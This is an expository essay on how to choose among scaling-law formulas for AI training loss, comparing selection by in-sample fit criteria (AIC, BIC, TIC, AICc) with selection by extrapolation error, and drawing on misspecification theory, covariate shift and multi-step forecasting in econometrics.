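# Choosing a scaling-law formula by how well it extrapolates or by how well it fits

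## Scaling laws and the formulas that compete to describe them

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to the computation used to train it, its number of adjustable parameters, or the amount of training data. Researchers fit the formula to small training runs and use it to predict large ones. Forecasters fit similar formulas to past AI systems, with the calendar date as the input, to predict later systems. "Scale" is a common name for all of these inputs. A scaling law is an empirical summary and, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, need not come with a complete causal mechanism. Usually several formulas fit the same runs about equally well. A researcher can then choose the one that fits the existing points most closely, or the one that best predicts larger runs left out of the fit. The two methods can pick different formulas, and which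 choice turns out better may depend on how far ahead the researcher is predicting.

In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) compared autoregressive language models, which predict tokens (words or pieces of words) one after another, with diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in a flexible order. For each kind, they trained a range of model sizes at five compute budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic), and estimated the lowest loss attainable at each budget. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

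They then fitted two formulas to the results for eight model variants. One lets the loss fall towards zero as compute grows, and the other lets it fall towards a floor. The typical error was 0.0059 nats without a floor and 0.0031 nats with a floor of 1.5, on losses between about 2.4 and 3.3. On a graph both curves pass through the points. Their published constants give these predictions for the autoregressive model:

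| Training compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of largest fitted budget | No floor (nats) | Floor of 1.5 (nats) | Gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1 | 2.38 | 2.39 | 0.01 |
| 3×10²⁰ | 3 | 2.22 | 2.25 | 0.03 |
| 10²¹ | 10 | 2.06 | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| 10²² | 100 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 0.16 |

A gap of 0.16 nats is large when converted into compute. The formula without a floor predicts a loss of 1.95 at about 2.5×10²¹ FLOPs, a quarter of the compute predicted by the formula with a floor. For a loss of 1.79, the formula with a floor predicts about twenty times as much compute as the formula without one.

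Wang and colleagues trained a few models at three times their largest fitted budget, but none at 10²² FLOPs. The best autoregressive model had a loss of 2.247, close to the prediction from the formula with a floor. They still used the formula without a floor for their main analysis, partly because the extra runs covered only three model sizes and partly because any floor from 1.2 to 1.8 nats fitted the original budgets nearly as well.

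### Who uses the predictions

Developers want such predictions because they cannot afford to experiment at full size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note in *Small-Scale Experiments* that experiments, not the final training run, now dominate the cost of developing a model. Developers can use a law fitted to small runs to predict roughly what a large run will achieve and to decide how to divide its budget between a bigger network and more data. According to *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), the leading laboratories project the performance of their largest runs almost exclusively with formulas whose only variable is compute.

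*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) lists other uses for scaling laws: planning how much data to collect in fields where data are scarce, such as medicine, and stopping unpromising training runs early. All of these uses depend on predicting the part of the curve that nobody has measured yet.

### Three formulas

The shape of a formula before anyone has fitted its constants is its functional form. The simplest one in use is the pure power law:

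L(C) = a · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, a sets the overall level and the exponent α sets how quickly the loss falls. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−α). For the autoregressive model of Wang and colleagues, α is 0.0618, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 13%. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − α · log C, so the pure power law is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes, where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed factor. *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed over 50 papers on scaling and found that 45 of them used a power law.

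The pure form cannot be right at every scale for language. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss left. The second form adds this remainder as a constant:

L(C) = E + a · C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The power law now describes only the excess loss, L − E. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive that halving the excess loss under this form takes 2^(1/α) times the compute. With E = 1.5 nats, the exponent α for the autoregressive model above is 0.147, so halving its excess loss takes about 110 times the compute.

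On log-log axes the excess loss is a straight line, but the loss itself is a curve that flattens as it nears E. The curve's slope is −α · (L − E)/L. For the autoregressive model, this is about −0.069 at the smallest budget and −0.055 at the largest. A straight line with a slope of −0.062 stays close to the curve over this range, which is why the pure power law fits so well. At 10²² FLOPs the curve's slope has shrunk to −0.034, while the line's is still −0.062.

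Leaving out the floor also changes the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the losses of six models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, with and without a floor. The exponents of the two fits differ by nearly a factor of two, and their mean squared errors by almost a factor of ten. A researcher can't settle which fit is right by plotting L − E and checking for a straight line, because that requires an accurate E, which usually has to come from the fit itself.

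The third form separates the two things that compute buys. Hoffmann and colleagues popularised it in 2022 in their work on a language model named Chinchilla, and most researchers call it the Chinchilla form:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is again the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the loss due to the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and α and β how quickly they shrink. (This α belongs to model size and differs from the exponent on compute above.) *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that refitted the form to data reconstructed from the original study, gives

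L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, each of the last two terms is about 0.36, and the predicted loss is 2.53. Enlarging the model without adding data can shrink only the first term, at most to zero, so the loss levels off near 2.17. Plotting the Chinchilla form against N on log-log axes therefore gives a separate curve for each amount of data, and each curve flattens at E + B/D^β, which approaches E only as D grows without limit.

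The Chinchilla form contains the one-variable form with a floor as a special case. Training compute C is roughly proportional to N times D. Minimising the loss at a fixed budget gives the condition α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β, so the two terms stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)), and both terms fall as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The loss is therefore E plus a power law in compute, whose exponent is about 0.18 with the refitted constants.

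### How researchers fit the constants

*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) divides the fitting problem into a scale variable, a functional form, a fitting loss that measures the mismatch between formula and data, and an optimiser that searches for the constants that minimise this loss. When several sets of constants fit equally well, the one the researcher reports depends on the optimiser.

Most fitting losses start from the log residual, r = log(measured loss) − log(predicted loss). A log residual of 0.01 is an error of about 1% whether the loss is large or small, so runs don't count more merely because their losses are higher. Least squares minimises the sum of r² over all runs. A common alternative is the Huber loss, which equals r²/2 when |r| is at most some threshold δ and δ · (|r| − δ/2) beyond it. Large residuals then count in proportion to their size rather than their square, which keeps one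 failed run from distorting the curve. *Chinchilla Scaling* follows Hoffmann and colleagues in setting δ to 0.001, an error of about 0.1%. Fitted Chinchilla forms often miss by close to 1% on average, so most points lie in the linear part and the method comes close to minimising the sum of |r|. Finding the best constants is also difficult, so the replication started the optimiser from a grid of 4,500 combinations.

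Least squares also has a reading in terms of probability. Suppose that each measured log loss equals the formula's value plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance σ². The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability density of the data under the formula, is then

−(n/2) · log(2πσ²) − S/(2σ²)

where n is the number of points and S is the sum of squared residuals. Whatever σ is, the constants that minimise S maximise the likelihood. Setting σ² to its own best value, S/n, leaves −(n/2) · [log(2πS/n) + 1], in which S is the only quantity that differs from one formula to another. Ranking formulas by maximum likelihood and ranking them by squared error therefore give the same order. (The Huber loss corresponds in the same way to errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution.)

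The opening case has 40 points, from eight variants at five budgets each. If the errors in nats are normal and independent, cutting the typical error from 0.0059 to 0.0031 raises the log-likelihood by 40 · ln(5.9/3.1), or about 26, which would be overwhelming evidence for a floor. But the errors are probably not independent, because a formula of the wrong shape misses neighbouring points in the same direction.

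### When every formula is wrong

A functional form is misspecified when no values of its constants make it match the true curve. Videau and colleagues show that the Chinchilla form is misspecified. It adds a term in model size N to a term in data D, which implies that a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. The mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D should therefore be zero everywhere, but when Videau and colleagues estimated it from a published grid of 404 training runs, it was nonzero throughout. The fitted form's errors were small in the middle of the grid but reached several percent at the corners, where model size and data were most out of balance, and neighbouring corners had errors of opposite sign. Changing the constants would shift these errors but not remove them.

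The one-variable form with a floor also has problems. In the data of *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), it misses the curvature at both ends of the compute range, and its exponent ranges from about 0.048 to about 0.074 depending on the assumed floor. Zhao and Ren, following earlier work on data scaling, describe a power law as the middle part of a longer curve. Models trained on very small datasets do no better than a best guess, those trained on very large ones reach the floor, and a single exponent describes only the range between them.

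More data does not correct a misspecified formula. As points accumulate, the formula's constants settle on the values that bring it closest to the truth on average over the scales sampled. Statisticians call these pseudo-true values, and they depend on where the points lie. Suppose the curve with a floor of 1.5 nats were exactly true for the autoregressive model. A pure power law fitted between 6×10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOPs would settle on an exponent near 0.062, and one fitted between 10²⁰ and 10²² on an exponent near 0.044. A thousand extra runs in the lower range would make the estimate of 0.062 more precise but would not make the prediction at 10²² more accurate.

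A scaling-law formula can be wrong in its details and still predict well at the scale someone cares about, so the practical choice is which wrong formula to use for a given prediction.

### Two selection rules

A selection rule picks one functional form from several. The first rule fits every form to all the points and picks the one with the lowest in-sample criterion, a score computed from the same points as the fit. The form with a floor becomes the pure power law when E is set to zero. When one form contains another in this way, the larger form can never fit worse, so squared error alone is not an adequate score. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for extra constants, as in the criteria AIC and BIC.

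The second rule is to set aside the largest runs, fit every form to the rest, and pick the one with the lowest extrapolation error, meaning error on points larger or later than any used in the fit. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measure it as the root-mean-square error in log loss, which is the square root of the average of (log predicted − log measured)². *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the same kind of measure, while *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) leaves out the largest models of each family and reports the average relative error on the target models. Ordinary cross-validation is a different test because it sets aside points at random, and most of those points have fitted neighbours on both sides. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports in-sample, cross-validation and extrapolation error separately for each formula, and argues that a scaling law's practical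 value comes from extrapolation. Most of the papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* report no meaningful validation of their fitted law.

Choosing by fit and choosing by extrapolation often lead to the same formula. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code and fitted both the Chinchilla form and a more flexible formula whose exponents vary with model size. The average errors on those models were 1.03% for the Chinchilla form and 0.82% for the flexible formula. On three further runs, each with a larger model or more data than any of the 117, the Chinchilla form's errors were 3.5%, 3.4% and 1.7%, and the flexible formula's were 0.9%, 0.1% and 1.0%. The formula that fit better also predicted better, but by a much wider margin than the difference in fit suggested. The two differ even more on the loss that further scaling would approach, which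 is 0.22 under the Chinchilla form, only about 14% below the best loss measured, and zero under the flexible formula.

Choosing by fit and choosing by extrapolation can also lead to different choices. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained an image model on growing amounts of data and fitted the power law plus floor to the results up to 500 million examples. An exponent of −0.24 fitted those points best, but −0.40 fitted them almost as well and gave much better predictions between one and two billion examples. These curves have the same functional form and differ only in their constants, but the two rules can also favor different forms.

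### How far ahead

Forecast distance is how far a prediction extends beyond the fitted data. For compute, parameters or data, it is the predicted scale divided by the largest fitted scale. The extra runs of Wang and colleagues are at a forecast distance of 3, and a run of 10²² FLOPs is at 100. For trends over time, it is the time between the last fitted date and the predicted date, so a line fitted to systems released by the end of 2023 and used to predict one from the end of 2025 has a forecast distance of two years. The two measures are comparable because an exponential trend is a straight line when the logarithm of the quantity is plotted against the date. Moving one year further along that line therefore corresponds to multiplying compute by a fixed factor in a power law.

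Errors grow with forecast distance even when the formula is right. Zhao and Ren point out that uncertainty about the exponent widens a forecast's error range in proportion to the logarithm of the distance. An exponent that is off by 0.005 shifts the predicted loss by about half a percent at a distance of 3, and by 2.3% at 100. A wrong formula adds further error, which may grow at different rates for different formulas.

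The remaining questions are whether the ranking of functional forms changes with forecast distance and, if it does, whether we can predict the change from the data in hand.

The opening case suggests why the ranking might change. Fixing the floor at 1.8 nats gives a typical in-sample error of 0.0039 nats, compared with 0.0059 for the pure power law. But even at a short forecast distance of 3, both formulas miss the autoregressive model's loss by 0.024 nats, one predicting too high and the other too low. The fixed-floor formula is still more accurate for the two diffusion models tested at the same budget.

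The second question matters because a change in ranking is of no use to someone who learns of it only after the large run. The natural check is a back-test, which fits the formulas to only the smaller or earlier points and scores them on the later points already in hand. How far ahead it can test depends on the range of the data. The five budgets of Wang and colleagues span a factor of 17. Predicting the largest from the two smallest gives a forecast distance of 10, but two points cannot determine the three constants of a power law plus floor, and no split of the five budgets comes near a distance of 100. More precise measurements may not help either. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) derives an upper limit on the irreducible loss and finds that the ranges of scale in published studies cannot test it at any precision, because the runs do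 not reach far enough down the curve.

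## What likelihood-based criteria choose when every candidate is wrong

A researcher who cannot back-test far enough may instead use criteria computed from the fit. The best known, AIC and BIC, are based on maximum likelihood. To understand which formula they choose when every candidate is wrong, it helps to start with the constants that maximum likelihood finds for a formula that no constants would make correct.

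### Where the constants settle

Suppose that a run at scale x has log loss y with true probability density p(y|x). A formula with constants θ, together with its assumed errors, gives the density f(y|x, θ). The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is

K(x, θ) = ∫ p(y|x) · log[p(y|x) / f(y|x, θ)] dy

This is the average loss in log density from using the formula in place of the truth. It is zero when the two densities are the same and positive otherwise.

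Maximum likelihood picks the θ with the highest average of log f over the n runs. As n grows, this average approaches its expected value, which is a quantity that does not involve θ minus

K̄(θ) = ∫ q(x) · K(x, θ) dx

Here q(x) is the density of the sampled runs along the scale axis. With enough runs, maximising the likelihood therefore minimises the divergence from the truth, averaged over the scales sampled. White showed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), after earlier work by Peter Huber, that even when the form is wrong, the estimates converge to a well-defined limit, the pseudo-true values described earlier. White also showed that the standard tests, including the likelihood-ratio test between nested forms, become invalid in this case.

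When the errors are normal with constant variance σ², the divergence at x is [μ(x) − m(x, θ)]²/(2σ²), where μ is the true average log loss and m is the formula's prediction. The constants θ that minimize the average divergence therefore give a least-squares approximation to the true curve, which weights each part of the curve by the number of runs there.

A simple case shows how this affects extrapolation. Let u be the base-10 logarithm of compute, measured from the middle of a sampled range that extends a distance h to either side. Suppose the true log loss is a straight line plus a slight bend, c · u², and the researcher samples the range evenly and fits a pure power law, which is a straight line on these axes. The best line has the slope of the true curve at the middle of the range, so the fitted exponent depends on where the runs lie. The line misses the curve by c · (u² − h²/3). The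 root-mean-square miss inside the range is about 0.30 · c · h². At a distance d beyond the upper edge, the miss is c · [(h + d)² − h²/3].

In the opening case, Wang and colleagues' compute budgets span a factor of 17, so h is about 0.61. At forecast distances of 3, 10 and 100, the miss is then about 10, 22 and 60 times the typical in-sample miss. These ratios do not depend on c, so a bend too small to notice in the fit can produce a large error at 100 times the compute.

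Scales where q(x) = 0 contribute nothing to K̄. If q(x) = 0 above 10²⁰ FLOPs, two possible true curves that match up to that point and differ beyond it produce the same data, and therefore the same likelihoods, fitted constants and ranking of formulas.

### AIC and Takeuchi's criterion

The maximised log-likelihood, written ℓ, overstates how well a formula would do on new runs, because the researcher has tuned its constants to the noise in the old ones. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion, from the early 1970s, corrects for this:

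AIC = −2ℓ + 2k

where k is the number of fitted constants, including the error variance. AIC estimates −2 times the log-likelihood that the fitted formula would give, on average, to a fresh set of n runs with the same distribution of scales. Except for a constant shared by all candidates, this is 2n times the average divergence K̄ at the fitted constants. A lower AIC is better.

The penalty has two equal parts. The fitted constants give the old runs a log-likelihood about t/2 higher than the best approximating constants would, and they give new runs one about t/2 lower. The total overstatement is t, and doubling it gives the penalty 2t. In general,

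t = tr(I · J⁻¹)

I is the average outer product of the gradient of log f with itself, J is minus the average matrix of second derivatives of log f, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Both averages use the best approximating constants. If the form is correct, I equals J, so the product is the identity matrix and t = k, which gives AIC. Díaz Rubio (2022), in *Model Selection and the Vectorial Misspecification-Resistant Information Criterion in Multivariate Time Series*, lists correct specification among AIC's assumptions, along with independent observations and approximately normal estimates.

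Takeuchi's criterion drops the assumption of correct specification and estimates both matrices from the data:

TIC = −2ℓ + 2 · tr(Î · Ĵ⁻¹)

The change can be very small. In the bent-curve example, if scales are drawn at random across the range and noise is negligible, all of the error comes from the wrong shape. The straight line has three constants (level, slope and error variance) and t is 22/7, so the penalty rises from 6 to about 6.3. It is also hard to estimate t from few runs. For a formula with four constants, this means estimating two symmetric matrices with ten distinct entries each, and many scaling curves have fewer than ten points.

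Takeuchi's criterion is a valid estimate of predictive fit even when the formula is wrong, but only for new runs at scales like the old ones. A wrong formula makes AIC's penalty inexact but doesn't change what AIC is meant to estimate. Both criteria also assume that future runs will have the same distribution of scales as past ones, and extrapolation violates that assumption.

### BIC

Gideon Schwarz's criterion of 1978 has a penalty that grows with the number of points:

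BIC = −2ℓ + k · log n

BIC approximates −2 times the log marginal likelihood. The marginal likelihood is the probability density of the data under a form, averaged over a prior distribution for its constants. If one candidate is true and all are equally probable beforehand, the form with the lowest BIC is approximately the one most likely to be true. This interpretation fails when every candidate is wrong.

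Even when every candidate is wrong, BIC selects the form with the smallest average divergence K̄ over the sampled scales, given enough independent runs. If two forms differ in K̄, the gap between their values of −2ℓ grows in proportion to n, while the penalties grow only as log n. If several forms tie for the smallest K̄, BIC selects the one with the fewest constants. AIC's penalty stays at 2 per constant as n grows, so AIC can keep selecting a form with unnecessary constants.

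Statisticians call this the difference between consistency and efficiency. A criterion is consistent if the probability that it selects the true form, or the best-fitting one, tends to one. It is efficient if the ratio of the selected form's loss to the lowest loss among the candidates tends to one. According to Díaz Rubio, BIC is consistent but not efficient, while AIC is efficient in some settings where the number of constants grows with the data. In the regression theory behind these results, the loss is the squared error at the sampled inputs, and neither property guarantees accurate predictions for a run 100 times larger.

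### A worked comparison

Suppose that a researcher has eight runs at evenly spaced values of log compute and fits a pure power law and a power law plus floor. These are invented log residuals, in thousandths:

- Pure power law: 10, 0, −10, −2, −6, 4, −2, 6
- Power law plus floor: 3, −1, −7, 3, −1, 7, −3, −1

The sum of squared residuals is 296 millionths for the pure form and 128 millionths for the form with a floor. Under the formula for normal errors given earlier, −2ℓ is −58.9 for the pure form and −65.6 for the form with a floor. Counting the error variance, the pure form has three constants and the form with a floor has four.

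When there are few data points, many researchers use AICc, a version of AIC corrected for small samples. With n data points and k estimated parameters, its penalty is 2kn/(n − k − 1), which approaches AIC's penalty of 2k as n grows.

| Criterion | Pure power law | Power law plus floor | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2ℓ | −58.9 | −65.6 | Floor |
| AIC | −52.9 | −57.6 | Floor |
| BIC | −52.7 | −57.3 | Floor |
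| AICc | −46.9 | −44.3 | Pure |

AIC and BIC nearly agree because BIC's penalty per constant is log 8, or 2.08, which is close to AIC's 2. AICc reverses the choice because the fourth constant raises its total penalty from 12 to 21.3. None of these calculations includes the scale of the target run, so the ranking would be the same whether the target were 3 or 100 times the largest run.

Published comparisons work with similarly small samples. Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, trained networks to predict how metals respond to light, using seven dataset sizes from 2,500 to 160,000 materials. They compared a pure power law, a power law plus a floor, and two "broken" power laws, whose exponent changes at some scale. AICc was lowest for a broken power law with an exponent of 0.15 to 0.18 at small sizes and 0.38 to 0.42 at large ones. The exponent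 changed at between about 27,000 and 52,000 materials, depending on the network, so only the last two or three sizes lie above the change. Predicting the benefit of a larger dataset means using the second exponent, which depends on those few points. AICc is calculated only from the sizes tested, so it would be the same if the exponent changed again just above 160,000.

With only seven points, AICc's penalty also grows steeply with the number of constants. If the error variance is again counted as an additional constant, the penalty is 28 for a curve with three constants and 70 for one with four. The four-constant curve would have to cut the sum of squares by a factor of about 400 to have the lower AICc.

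Criteria can also rank one formula first when the evidence for it is weak. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) compared several formulas for language-model loss by AICc and BIC. The chosen formula had the lowest values of both among the candidates with 18 constants, but its errors on longer training runs left out of the fit were comparable to those of the best alternative. The ranking varied when the researchers resampled the data and refitted, and they did not treat the chosen formula as uniquely correct.

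*Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) found that fit and extrapolation favored different formulas. It tracked how many rules simple discovery systems accumulated over repeated rounds. On 213 short runs, AIC was lowest for a stretched exponential in 49% of cases and for a power law in 16%. For BIC, the figures were 41% and 22%. Yet the pure power law gave the best out-of-sample forecasts on the toy data. On five runs of at least 200 rounds, a saturating power law was best every time. The short runs ended before saturation, so they could not determine the constant that controls it. These are toy systems, but a loss floor far below the measured losses is hard to estimate for the same reason.

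### Likelihood as a running forecast

It would be wrong to conclude that likelihood measures only fit to known points. Philip Dawid proposed what he called the prequential approach, from "predictive" and "sequential", in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). A forecaster takes the data in order, predicts each point from those before it, and scores the prediction once the point is known. The log marginal likelihood is already a total of this kind:

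log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each term is the log of the probability density that the form assigns to the next point, with its constants updated on the earlier points. The identity follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whether or not the form is correct.

This decomposition also explains BIC's penalty, which reflects the poorer early forecasts of forms with more constants. If the form is correct, a forecast made after i points loses about k/(2i) in log score on average, because its k constants are estimated. Adding these losses from 1 to n gives about (k/2) · log n, and doubling gives BIC's penalty of k · log n.

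If the runs are in order of scale, each term measures how well the formula forecasts the next scale up. The five budgets in the opening case are a factor of two apart on average, and the seven dataset sizes of Großmann and colleagues double at each step. The likelihood therefore rewards accurate extrapolation at a forecast distance of about 2. Each new run is added to the fit, and the constants are re-estimated before the next forecast. A formula whose exponent drifts slowly with scale can therefore score well, even though a single forecast across the whole range would fail.

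Reordering the data does not change the log marginal likelihood, as Fong and Holmes (2020) point out in *On the marginal likelihood and crossvalidation*. They also prove that it equals the sum of cross-validation scores over every possible size of held-out set, averaged over all the held-out sets of each size. Some of those sets contain only the largest runs, so the sum includes forecasts over longer distances. But it also includes forecasts that fill gaps between known points, and a researcher can't change the balance between the two by reordering. Criteria that score predictions several steps ahead weight the longer forecasts separately.

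The early terms cause a further problem when data are scarce. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms are predictions made from, on average, less than 5% of the available training data. The first prediction uses no data and depends entirely on the prior. In one of their examples, 100 points come from a sloping line. With a moderate prior on the slope, the log marginal likelihood is −156.3 for the line and −158.8 for a constant, which correctly favours the line. With a very wide prior, the line's value falls to −160.8, below the constant's.

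Fong and Holmes suggest setting aside some data for preparatory training and scoring only the predictions made after it. In the example, the line then scores higher under every prior they tried, whether the preparatory share is 10%, 50% or 90%. BIC's formula contains no prior, but the difficulty remains because BIC approximates the marginal likelihood well only when n is large.

### Reweighting the runs

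Since the best approximating constants depend on which scales the researcher sampled, another remedy is to change how much each run counts. Statisticians call the general problem covariate shift: the inputs have one distribution in the data and another where the predictions will be used, while the relation between input and output stays the same. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, proposed maximising

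Σ w(xᵢ) · log f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ), with w(x) = q_target(x) / q(x)

where q_target is the distribution of scales that the researcher wants to predict. A scale that is twice as common in the target as in the data gets a weight of 2. On average the weights cancel the sampling density, so the best approximating constants become those for the target scales. Shimodaira showed that this ratio is the best weight for a misspecified form when data are plentiful. For a correct form, equal weights are best. With moderate amounts of data the best choice lies in between, and Shimodaira selected it with a variant of the information criterion.

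Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved stronger versions of both results. When the form is correct, ordinary maximum likelihood is as good as any method up to a constant factor, even for targets outside the data. In their linear-regression example, the error bound grows with the square of the distance from the centre of the data to the centre of the target, and shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the pure power law were exactly true, four times as many runs would roughly compensate for a target twice as far away in log compute. When the form is misspecified, ordinary maximum likelihood can give the wrong constants for the target no matter how many runs there are, while the weighted version converges to the right ones.

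The result for the weighted version requires w(x) to be bounded. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing theory assumes either such a bound or exact knowledge of the ratio, and tries to relax this. But even with an unbounded ratio, the target must overlap the data at least slightly, because reweighting can only give more weight to relevant runs that are already in the data.

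Even when some runs are at the target budgets, weighting can discard too much of the data. Suppose a researcher has one run at each of five budgets and wants the best predictions at the top two. Those two runs get a weight of 2.5 each and the other three get zero, which leaves too few points to fit a power law plus floor.

In the usual scaling-law problem, the target is larger than every run in the data, so there is no overlap. This makes q_target zero at every sampled scale, so every weight is zero. The weighted log-likelihood is then zero for all values of the constants, and maximising it cannot favour any values over others. At the target scale the ratio divides by zero, but there is no run there to weight.

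A researcher can still give more weight to the largest runs as a rule of thumb. For the bent curve described earlier, fitting the straight line only to the upper half of the sampled range cuts the miss by about 45% at a forecast distance of 3 and by about 21% at 100. But it also discards half the runs and halves the range, which makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large. As the weight concentrates at the upper edge, a noiseless fit approaches the tangent to the curve there. The tangent's miss is c · d², which is about a fifth of the original miss at a distance of 3 and three-fifths of it at 100.

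## Criteria that score prediction several steps ahead

Reweighting the runs still measures a formula's error only at scales where runs exist. Forecasters of economic time series face a similar problem, because their models are wrong and they often need to predict a value many months ahead. They have developed criteria that measure a model's error at that distance. In this literature, a step is one unit of time, and h is the number of steps ahead. On a scaling curve, a step corresponds to multiplying compute by a fixed factor, such as two.

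### Iterated and direct prediction

An autoregression predicts the next value of a series from its recent values. With one lag, and a series that varies around zero, the model is

y(t+1) = φ · y(t) + error

To predict further ahead, a forecaster can iterate the model: predict the next value, treat the prediction as if it were data, and predict again. After h rounds the forecast is φ^h · y(t). The alternative is direct prediction, which fits a separate regression for each h:

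y(t+h) = β_h · y(t) + error

The coefficient β_h minimises the squared error over all pairs of observed values h steps apart.

If the one-lag model is correct, β_h equals φ^h, and the two methods agree when data are plentiful. With limited data, iterating is more precise. Suppose the errors have variance σ² and the series has n values. Estimating the coefficient then adds about 4φ²σ²/n to the expected squared error of an iterated two-step forecast, and about (1 + 3φ²)σ²/n to that of a direct forecast. With φ = 0.5, these amounts are σ²/n and 1.75σ²/n. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) gives the general rule that iterating is more efficient in large samples if the model is perfectly specified.

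If the model is wrong, β_h and φ^h can be far apart. A series from the simulations of Hsu, Ing and Tong (2019), in *On model selection from a finite family of possibly misspecified time series*, shows this well. Each value depends on the last two:

w(t+1) = 0.15 · w(t) + 0.5 · w(t−1) + error

With this error variance, w has variance 1. The correlation is 0.15/(1 − 0.5) = 0.3 between neighbouring values of w, 0.15 · 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.545 between values two steps apart, and 0.15 · 0.545 + 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.232 between values three steps apart.

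Fitting a one-lag model to a long stretch of this series gives φ = 0.3. Iterating that model gives a two-step coefficient of 0.09, while direct regression gives 0.545. The two-step error variance is 0.910 for the iterated forecast, 0.703 for the direct forecast, and 0.698 for the correct two-lag model, so direct prediction removes nearly all of the extra error caused by using the wrong model.

The choice of predictor also depends on h. Suppose the forecaster can use only one past value, either the latest, w(t), or the one before it, w(t−1), and fits the coefficient directly for each h. The error variances are:

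| Predictor | One step ahead | Two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Latest value, w(t) | 0.910 | 0.703 |
| Previous value, w(t−1) | 0.703 | 0.946 |

The previous value is the better predictor one step ahead but the worse one two steps ahead. A forecaster who chooses it for its one-step error and also uses it two steps ahead gets an error variance 35% higher than necessary. More data would not reduce this excess, because the figures assume unlimited data.

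*The Granularity Paradox* also warns that a biased coefficient makes iterated errors compound exponentially. Whether this happens depends on the series. If the true coefficient φ is 0.95 and the estimate is 0.96, the error in φ^h grows from 0.01 at one step to 0.08 at 20 steps, then falls back to 0.01 at 100 steps, because both forecasts return to the mean. If the true φ is 1 and the estimate is 1.01, the error is 0.22 at 20 steps and 1.7 at 100. Unlimited compounding is therefore more of a danger for series with a persistent trend or growth than for series that fluctuate around a fixed level.

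Results on real data are mixed. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites Marcellino and colleagues' finding that iterated forecasts are typically more accurate unless the model is badly misspecified. *Forecasting in small open emerging economies Evidence from Thailand* (2025) cites other applications in which direct forecasts did better at longer distances and iterated forecasts did well only at very short ones. Its own results for Thailand are mostly similar, although one of its iterated models also improved with distance. A forecaster can't tell in advance how badly a model is misspecified, which is a reason to use a criterion to choose between direct and iterated forecasts.

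### Choosing a model and an estimator for each distance

Bhansali's *Asymptotically efficient autoregressive model selection for multistep prediction* proposes choosing the number of lags separately for each horizon h. The forecaster fits a direct regression with each candidate number of lags, k, and computes the variance of its h-step residuals. Ritei Shibata's 1980 criterion multiplies this variance by about 1 + 2k/n, and the forecaster picks the k with the lowest result. The penalty is close to AIC's, but the residuals measure error h steps ahead instead of one. Bhansali derived a lower bound on the squared prediction error of the direct method and showed that this rule attains it in large samples.

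According to Hsu and colleagues, Shibata's theory assumes that the list of candidate models grows with the data, so misspecification shrinks as the best candidate gets closer to the truth. If a researcher compares only three or four fixed formulas, even the best one may stay misspecified however much data there is.

Bhansali's rule also assumes that the forecaster will predict directly. Schorfheide (2005), in *VAR forecasting under misspecification*, allowed a choice between direct and iterated prediction. A vector autoregression, or VAR, predicts several series at once from their joint past. For each number of lags, the forecaster can either estimate the constants by maximum likelihood and iterate the model, or choose the constants that minimise the h-step squared error. A modified version of another of Shibata's criteria, the final prediction error, selects the number of lags and the estimator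 together. Schorfheide concluded that under severe misspecification it is better to use the multi-step error to estimate the constants too.

The two-lag series above shows why the choices should be made together. Two steps ahead, the error variance is 0.698 for the correct two-lag model and 0.703 for the direct one-lag regression. By the usual large-sample approximation, estimating the constants adds about 0.91/n to the error variance of the iterated two-lag forecast and 0.78/n to that of the direct one-lag forecast. With fewer than about 26 observations, the misspecified one-lag regression therefore predicts slightly better than the correct model. A forecaster who first chose the number of lags by one-step fit would probably never consider the one-lag regression.

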